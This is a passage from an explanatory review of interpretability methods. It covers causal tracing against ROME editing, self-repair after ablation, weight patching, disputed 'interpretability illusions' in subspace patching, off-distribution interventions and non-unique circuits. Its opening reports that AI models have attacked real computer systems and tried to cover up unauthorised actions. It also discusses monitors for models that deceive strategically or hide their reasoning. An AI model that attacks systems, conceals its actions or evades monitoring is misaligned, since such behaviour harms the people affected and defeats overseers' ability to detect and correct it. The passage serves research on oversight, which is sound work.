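A year later, Lindsey gave more urgent reasons for Anthropic's similar change. Anthropic and others worry that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that inspect activations could catch some of what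 the text leaves out.

The other reason is that models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To investigate such an incident, researchers need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to act.

Anthropic still does basic research on how models think and generalise. But Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are an example of practical success without a guarantee. Their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, yet AI agents using them did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, in some cases without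 access to that model's training data. Lindsey adds that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Monitoring and investigation need different kinds of evidence. A monitor can rely on correlation alone if the correlation holds wherever people use the model. An investigator who says that a sentence in the prompt caused an attack is claiming that the attack would not have happened without it. This kind of practical work therefore depends on causal claims about single events, which are among the hardest to support.

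### How a good score can mislead

A proxy task can diverge from the real goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only on explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data, though this protects only against divergences that someone thinks to look for.

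Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They argue that a theory of identifiability would have let researchers predict the failure of autoencoder-based probes on unfamiliar data. DeepMind's team uses the same kind of failure as evidence for proxy tasks, because testing on a task exposed the problem after months of improving reconstruction had not. The history supports the DeepMind team's account of how researchers found the problem, but it doesn't answer Joshi and colleagues' question about which other proxy successes won't carry over to the goal.

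Some critics fear that scores will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so only research that beats them survives. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical benefits of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. This dispute is mainly about which research to fund, and a finding that began in open-ended curiosity still needs evidence before anyone relies on it.

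### How much identification a task needs

The practical objection to demanding identification is that it could block useful work. Proofs of identifiability assume conditions, such as sufficiently independent variation in the data, that may be hard to verify for a large model trained on much of the internet. If Anthropic had required a unique account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, it could not have used steering in the audit.

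Neither position paper demands that much. Lin and Liu ask researchers to disclose their assumptions, and would exempt papers that make no causal claim. They recognise that the required sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different degrees of identification. A linear classifier can work even if the recovered features are linear mixtures of the true ones. Steering may only require isolating the subspace that contains a concept, without separating the directions inside it. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires separating the individual elements.

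Neither camp accepts low reconstruction error and plausible feature labels as sufficient evidence, and both want predictions that could fail, including on data unlike the data that produced the finding. They differ more when no good test is available, as often happens with models that don't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues usually recommend waiting until models are capable enough to provide a better proxy. Joshi and colleagues hope to use causal theory to predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on, though they list this as an open research question.

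## Does the place where an intervention works show where information is held?

Suppose copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A researcher may say that the model holds the tower's location at that site. That claim could mean three things. Earlier layers might work out the location, which then only passes through the site. The site might compute the location itself, by taking in "Eiffel Tower" and adding "Paris". Or the weights there might store the fact, so that the model could not recall it without the changes training made to those weights.

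Activation patching directly supports only the claim that information passes through the patched site. When Lincroft and colleagues patched at "Tower", for example, they showed that the state there contained something that later layers turn into "Paris", but not which earlier layer had produced it.

To test whether a particular MLP layer computes the location, a researcher has to separate the layer's input from its output. She restores the clean input but holds the layer's output at its corrupted value. If the answer no longer recovers, and restoring the output alone brings the answer back, the layer adds something that its input didn't supply in a usable form. Meng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 XL, although on groups of layers.

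The claim that a layer stores a fact is a claim about its weights, which none of these experiments changes. A layer could also produce the same results by translating an answer that earlier layers had already retrieved. Meng and colleagues therefore also edited the weights and took the success of their edits in the middle layers as confirmation that the model stored its facts there.

### Edits work where tracing finds little

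That confirmation was based on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing and editing also agree for individual facts. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, then a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 18 should be hard to change by editing layer 6.

The experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject of a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer. The tracing score for each fact and layer was the share of that lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers.

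They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing scores and rewrite scores was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had tracing peaks outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods target, but the edits still worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

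ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model answer a noised prompt correctly, which closely copies the set-up of tracing. Checks with GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and other measures of success, including reworded prompts and similar subjects, gave the same overall result.

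Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing give different information. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input and swapping whole layers usually badly damages a model.

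The result removes the support that editing seemed to give to claims about storage, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is hardly evidence that the fact was stored there before. Tracing is still evidence about activations, and Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME also works better on average than at other tokens. But they describe tracing as measuring where a model stores facts. Tracing only restores activations, so the lack of correlation between its results and editing success may equally mean that it never located storage.

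### Later layers can hide the effect of a removal

Even removing a component, which looks like a more direct test, can fail to reveal that the model relies on information there, because other components may compensate. In the name-choosing task, backup name movers take over when a researcher removes the regular ones. Part of the explanation is copy suppression, in which some heads lower the logit of a word that earlier parts of the network already favour. Once the name movers are gone, these heads have less to suppress. The researchers who found the backups suspected that dropout was the cause, since this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backups.

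McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They measured each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect was what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect was the effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers that use it.

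To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer and measured the direct effects of all the others again. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Removing an attention layer that promoted the preferred answer also made late MLP layers lower that answer's logit less than they normally did.

Some invented numbers show how the two reactions combine:

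| Part of the network | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer under study | +3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Later MLP layer | −1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The removed layer contributed 3.0 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.9. The later layers make up the other 2.1, or 70%. McGrath and colleagues found about the same share at middle layers of the real model. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all the recovery came from MLP layers that subtracted less from the logit. A model can therefore withstand a removal without a spare copy of the missing information.

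Even where another attention layer compensates for the removed one, it may replace only the lost logit. The removed layer might also have supplied information that later layers use in other ways, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the compensating layer supplies that information too.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single heads and on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined it as

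$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. But the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that self-repair offsets a fixed share of every component's contribution.

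Rushing and Nanda also found that part of the repair, possibly 30%, involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the factor before the removal, $S'$ is the factor afterwards and nothing else reacts, then

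$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 (invented numbers), removing that contribution lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because the rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit and increases the loss from 0.5 to 0.51. The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the tokens examined when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero.

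A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does little in the normal run, because the rest of the network may compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that networks are more likely to withstand the removal of more important components. Freezing everything downstream isolates a component's direct contribution, but it excludes the component's effects through later layers. Researchers therefore need to measure both total and direct effects. An automated search that ranks components by total effect will tend to miss those whose removal the network compensates for best.

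It is unclear why networks repair themselves, since nobody removes their attention heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favours robustness. Rushing and Nanda prefer the explanation that each layer improves a running prediction of the next token, so later layers would automatically correct some of the damage, but they offer only preliminary evidence for it.

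### Patching weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses storage more directly. The researchers give the same prompt to a base model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one neuron or attention head from the instruction-trained model into the base model and check whether the base model's internal state moves towards that of the instruction-trained model.

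To score this, they use a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction, found by averaging the difference between activations with and without it. If $F$ is the similarity between a model's state and this direction, the effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with trained weights for } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}\right]$$

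For comparison, they copied the component's *activation* from the trained model and scored it in the same way. The two experiments can give different results for the same head. Its activation may differ between the models only because earlier layers send it different input. Copying the activation then transfers the effect of changes in those earlier layers, which copying the head's weights would not do.

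On the task of answering in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons write the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on. If so, activation patching finds a bottleneck through which the instruction passes.

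Their evidence that early neurons supply these heads is less independent of weight patching than it looks. When they traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads in this task, an average of 51% of the neurons they found matched those from weight patching. But the tracing also scored neurons by how training had changed their weights, so some agreement was likely. The restoration test has a similar bias because it copies weights, and weight patching had selected neurons for the effect of copying their weights. For heads, the researchers copied only the query and output weights, because several heads can share key and value weights. They would therefore have missed any changes that training made to a head's key or value weights.

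The method also requires a suitable pair of models. It finds where further training made a difference, but much of the ability to write in capital letters was presumably already in the base model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and restrict their analysis to six tasks for which they could extract a reliable instruction direction. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient shortcut took seconds, but in the larger model it agreed with the exact method on only about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

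### Facts spread over many neurons

It may be a mistake to look for a single place where a model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and together they form several paths to the answer. Researchers can therefore often tell from the neurons how a model recalls a fact, even though no single neuron is responsible for the recall.

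Removing one part can also have little effect because other paths working at the same time are already sufficient. With this simple redundancy, the other paths continue as before, whereas under self-repair, later components change what they contribute after the removal. The final answer alone can't distinguish the two, but measuring direct effects before and after the removal can.

A neuron that represents a concept related to a fact doesn't necessarily store the fact. Switching off a neuron that promotes "John" might weaken a model's answers about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but the neuron's output contains neither fact because it only makes the name more or less likely. Each association depends on what activates the neuron, which is determined by its input weights and what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

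Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated the same danger in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip, whose workings engineers fully understand, while it ran three video games. One method was the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a part does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors performed small general operations, such as part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to call them the transistors for Donkey Kong. The program for the game was stored in separate memory, outside the processor.

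Lesions can therefore mislead in both directions. In the chip, they made general-purpose parts look specific to one game, and in language models, self-repair makes active parts look idle. The comparison is limited, however, because a language model without a search tool or database has only its weights and the prompt. When it recalls a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, the information must come from the weights. It remains open how many weights this takes and whether the same weights also serve other facts.

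### What would count as evidence of storage

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the site is necessary for the change, or whether another site would have worked better. Evidence that a site stores information would have to include these comparisons.

Weight patching could test more directly where a model stores a single fact. A researcher could take two identical copies of a model, briefly train one on texts about an invented landmark in Oslo, and then copy its weights into the other, one layer at a time. If only one layer's weights transfer the fact, including to reworded questions, that is good evidence that training stored it in that layer. Restoring that layer's old weights in the trained model should also remove the fact. If the fact transfers only when many layers are copied together,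 the model has stored it across those layers. The test would still apply only to facts learned through brief training like this, and a model may store a fact differently if it appeared thousands of times in the original training data.

A claim that information has been removed needs a further check, because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on direct questions is therefore not enough to show removal. The researcher should also try other wordings, look for the information in the activations, and see whether a little retraining on unrelated text brings it back. Retraining on the fact itself would not show that the information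 had remained, since the model could learn it again.

The strictest test would delete one fact and leave everything related to it intact. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), which compares memory research on brains and language models, reports that nobody can yet do this precisely in either. That may be partly a shortcoming of the editing methods. But if a model recalls the Eiffel Tower's location with the same neurons that it uses for France, Paris and other towers, there may be no set of weights that holds only that fact.

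## Do interventions put the network in states it would never reach?

The result of an intervention is evidence about normal operation only if the network responds to the altered state as it would to one that a real input produces. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it shaped the network's responses only to states that arose from training texts. Grant and colleagues warn that some experiments may produce states far from those by multiplying a feature's strength by as much as 15.

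Even when the values come from another run, a swap along one direction combines parts of two activations, and there may be no input that produces the combination.

### How two useless directions make a useful one

Distributed alignment search picks a direction because swapping activations along it changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can be a mixture of two others, neither of which normally carries the variable.

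Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. An input $x$ gives three hidden units the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which is $x$. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is always zero. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^{\top} h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top} h_{\text{base}}\big)\, v$$

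If the base input is 1, the source input is 3, and the direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the first two units equally, the formula adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the base activation.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, both in full | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
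| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same effect on the output as patching the third unit, which does carry the signal. This works because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the second unit, which can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first unit "causally disconnected" and one like the second "dormant". They call the conclusion that the network stores $x$ in the mixture of the two an "illusion".

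### The experiment on the name-choosing task

Real MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the activations of a layer's 3,072 neurons to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on anything later in the network.

Makelov and colleagues searched for the position of the repeated name in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from zero), at the last token. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position, and the name movers, which read it. The original circuit study had found that it contributes little to the task. They trained one direction on pairs of prompts and tested it on prompts with new names and a new template, where only the order of the two names differed within each pair. Their main measure was the share of the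 logit difference that a patch removed:

$$1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{original}}}$$

At 100% the two names are tied, and at 200% the model's preference has fully reversed. They also trained a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, then split each direction into a disconnected part and a remainder and patched along each part separately.

| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
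|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The remainder | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, even though the part they removed can't influence any later layer. Swapping all the neurons at once, which includes a swap along this direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so for that column Makelov and colleagues used the directions that the three name movers' queries ignore. This is why the disconnected part still had a small effect.)

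A single direction might be too narrow to capture what the MLP does. With 100 dimensions, the MLP patch removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% when the disconnected parts and the remainders were patched as separate directions. The same change made little difference in the residual stream, where the patch removed 190% before and 200% after.

In a further test, Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real layer's. They trained a direction on its neurons and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect than the direction from the real layer. The search therefore seems to succeed because the layer sits between heads that communicate through the residual stream, regardless of what the layer has learned. They expect to find such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating parts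 of a circuit.

The same reasoning may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing showed little effect. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction of the MLP's neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. So an edit can work by activating a dormant path, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

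### The reply from the developers of the search method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the experiments and the word "illusion". In the name task, the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, while the model normally answers correctly about 91% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the logit measure, because a patch that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50% without changing the answer.

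That example is far from the experiment's conditions. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so a patch that removes 46.7% of it would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues had also argued in advance that one of several components rarely changes the answer alone, since four heads write the position signal and three read it.

The objection to their experiment on facts is stronger. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact.

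When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP neurons. Both groups therefore agree that the residual stream is the better place to look. Accuracy rose from 11% to 69% across layer 8, mostly through attention, but no single head in that layer scored above zero. This fits the original study's finding that several heads carry the position together.

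Their main theoretical argument is that a faithful direction can fail the test too. In the toy network, everyone accepts that the third unit carries the signal. The output depends only on the activation along (0, 2, 1), so the part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 3, using this shorter vector in the patching formula raises the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3, or 20% of the intended change.

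The result depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction it spans, which means rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 3. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Even with rescaling, the test is uninformative in the toy network, because (1, 1, 0) passes it as well. The output is a single number, so after removing the disconnected part, every direction that affects the output becomes (0, 2, 1). The test is informative in GPT-2 because $W_{\text{out}}$ has 768 outputs instead of one.

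### What the dispute turns on

The two groups also disagree about how to describe the toy network. Its output, $2h_2 + h_3$, can be rewritten as

$$(h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3$$

On every real input this equals $x - x + x$. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes only the first bracket, so the output is $3 - 1 + 1 = 3$. Wu and colleagues argue that the network can be seen as copying its input in two ways, and that the patch shows something about how its representations are distributed. Makelov and colleagues prefer the simpler description, in which the second unit is inactive and the third carries the input to the output.

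We can't choose between these descriptions by algebra alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a rotated coordinate system, (1, 1, 0) becomes the direction that carries the signal, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. They argue from the architecture of real models. A rotation that made the MLP direction look meaningful in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they think explanations should keep such parts separate because heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that layer after layer contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

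Someone who only wants to control the output can use the MLP direction without settling this dispute. Makelov and colleagues have the better case when the goal is to explain ordinary answers, because two contributions that cancel on every input don't affect any of those answers. The random-weights result also suggests that the direction is weak evidence of what this particular MLP learned.

Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions operate by construction on the activations that inputs can produce. That is true of the two activations being combined, but no input gives the result, (2, 1, 1). No input gives (1, 0, 3) either, which is the result of patching the third unit. If that patch is acceptable, an unnatural state alone doesn't invalidate an experiment.

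### How often interventions leave the normal range

Grant and colleagues call an activation "divergent" if it lies outside the range the network produces naturally, and they show that simple swaps of neuron values can easily produce one. Suppose a pair of neurons can take any values on or inside a circle of radius $r$ around zero. Combining the first value of $(r, 0)$ with the second value of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about 1.41 times as far from the centre as the circle allows. They also prove that for any convex range (one without dents or holes), some swap leads outside it unless the range is a box aligned with the neurons. In a box, each neuron can take any of its values regardless of the others, which is unlikely when neurons respond to related things.

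They then measured divergence in language models with the earth mover's distance. If one imagines the natural and altered activations as two clouds of points, this is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud have to move to form the other. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with natural activations. They tested three methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct
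- replacing activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions
- swapping learned subspaces, as in the Alpaca study of prices

All three produced more divergence than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the original studies' conclusions wrong, because the divergence doesn't show whether the network responded abnormally.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

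Divergence is harmless to most claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. In the state (1, 0, 3), the first and third units have a combination of values that no input could produce, but the rest of the network doesn't use the first unit. Grant and colleagues describe another harmless case, in which later layers use only the sign of a variable. If a swap changes the variable's value from 5 to 2, its combination with the other variables may be new, but its sign is the same, so the network responds as before.

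An intervention can mislead researchers when it activates a path that stays inactive on natural inputs. In one worked example, three units feed a sum, and the network outputs "class A" if the sum is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input of either class activates the third. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation. The sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so the network outputs "class A", as she predicted. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, so her result doesn't show how the network recognises class A.

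Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the range spanned by natural class-A activations. In this example, that returns the sum to zero, which they take as confirmation that the answer depended on divergence. But class A has only two forms here, and the nearest point is halfway between them, so it isn't a natural activation either. The sum at that point is therefore little evidence of how the network treats real members of the class.

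Harm can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third answer, C, which depends partly on a separate context value. After the same intervention, the network answers A when that value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. In ordinary runs, no value below 1 produces C. A researcher who tests the intervention only with values below 0.75 would see the predicted answer every time and miss the side effect. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

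Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Activating the silent third unit undermines the claim that the network normally recognises class A this way, but not the claim that this edit makes the network answer "class A" on the inputs tested.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the training objective of distributed alignment search. Suppose a swap should leave the network with variable $u$ from the source and variable $w$ from the base. They collect natural activations from inputs that really have both values, average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the distance between the patched activation $\hat h$ and this target:

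$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ sets how much closeness counts relative to getting the predicted answer. In the language model from the Alpaca study, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

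The clearest numbers come from a small classifier trained on artificial data with ten classes and two variables that matter. Replacing the usual objective with a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces for those variables reduced the earth mover's distance by almost 80%, from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes they hadn't seen. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy, but the runs used different objectives, which may account for part of the relationship.

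A smaller distance doesn't guarantee that every dormant path stays inactive. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence, which Grant and colleagues can't reliably distinguish from the harmful kind. In addition, the target activations are chosen using labels from the algorithm under test. If the network doesn't use that algorithm's variables, the penalty pulls the patched activation towards an average that may have no special meaning for the network.

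### Checks for a careful study

| Check | Explanation that a good result counts against |
|---|---|
| Remove the disconnected part of the direction, rescale the rest and patch again | The effect depends on a difference that later layers can't read |
| Repeat the search after giving the layer random weights | Almost any layer in that place would give the same result |
| Find which components write to the direction in ordinary runs | The direction is silent until someone patches it |
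| Test on new names, facts and sentence templates | The direction only returns answers it learned in training |
| Compare patched and natural activations, with a natural baseline | The intervention moves the network far outside its normal range |
| Repeat the intervention in varied contexts | It has side effects that the original prompts don't reveal |

The residual-stream direction in the name task passed the third check. Makelov and colleagues found that only the S-inhibition heads had outputs along this direction that depended on the order of the names. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier contribution at that token position passes through it, so none can bypass the patch.

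Patching a whole layer is also informative, but a null result could mean either that the layer does nothing for the task or that it contains two signals that cancel each other out.

For the last check, Grant and colleagues propose isolating the divergence. The researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the patched one, fits a flat surface through them, and measures how far and in what direction the patched activation departs from that surface. She then adds this departure to natural activations from many other contexts. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, she can treat the divergence as harmless in those contexts. She cannot test every context, so a model used for many purposes may still respond differently in one she left out.

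## Does the evidence pick out one mechanism?

Even when an intervention keeps a network close to its normal states, several explanations of what the network is doing may predict the same result. The explanation is then not identifiable. One way to find out how often this happens is to study a network small enough that researchers can list and test every possible explanation.

### Every explanation of a small network

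In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network as a separate circuit, with everything else deleted, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

Next they looked for the logic gate that each neuron in a circuit might compute. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 1.5. The researchers accepted any interpretation that was consistent with the gates they had assigned to earlier neurons, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

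Starting from an algorithm didn't pick out one mechanism. One can build XOR from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two such algorithms. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These counts overstate the number of mechanisms, because adding a useless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. It is more worrying that both algorithms succeed, since they give different accounts of the network's intermediate computations.

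The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Two circuits for choosing a name

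Pretrained language models are too large for such a search, but two good circuits for one task are enough to show that neither is unique. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that choose the right name when zeros replace every edge outside the circuit. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimised

$$L_{\text{answers}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

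Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $R$ the set of edges already found. Each edge has a learned score $l_e$, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the search keeps the edge. The first three terms reward right answers, few edges, and a circuit whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term, the repulsion penalty, grows when the search keeps edges from $R$. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the last three terms.

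This produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Their components overlapped by 64%, so the circuits differ mainly in how those components connect. Without the penalty, two searches with different random starting values shared 18.5% of their combined edges. On grammar and code-completion tasks, the penalty gave pairs of accurate circuits that shared 5% to 11% of their edges.

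Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, but one of their own results counts against this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit could produce the answer independently, the model should still have performed well. Either some of the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or other parts of the network interfere once the first circuit is removed.

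### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that each edge $e$ adds a fixed amount to each logit on each test prompt, and write these amounts as one list $s_e$ of $D$ numbers. The effect of a circuit $C$ is then the sum of its edges' lists:

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e$$

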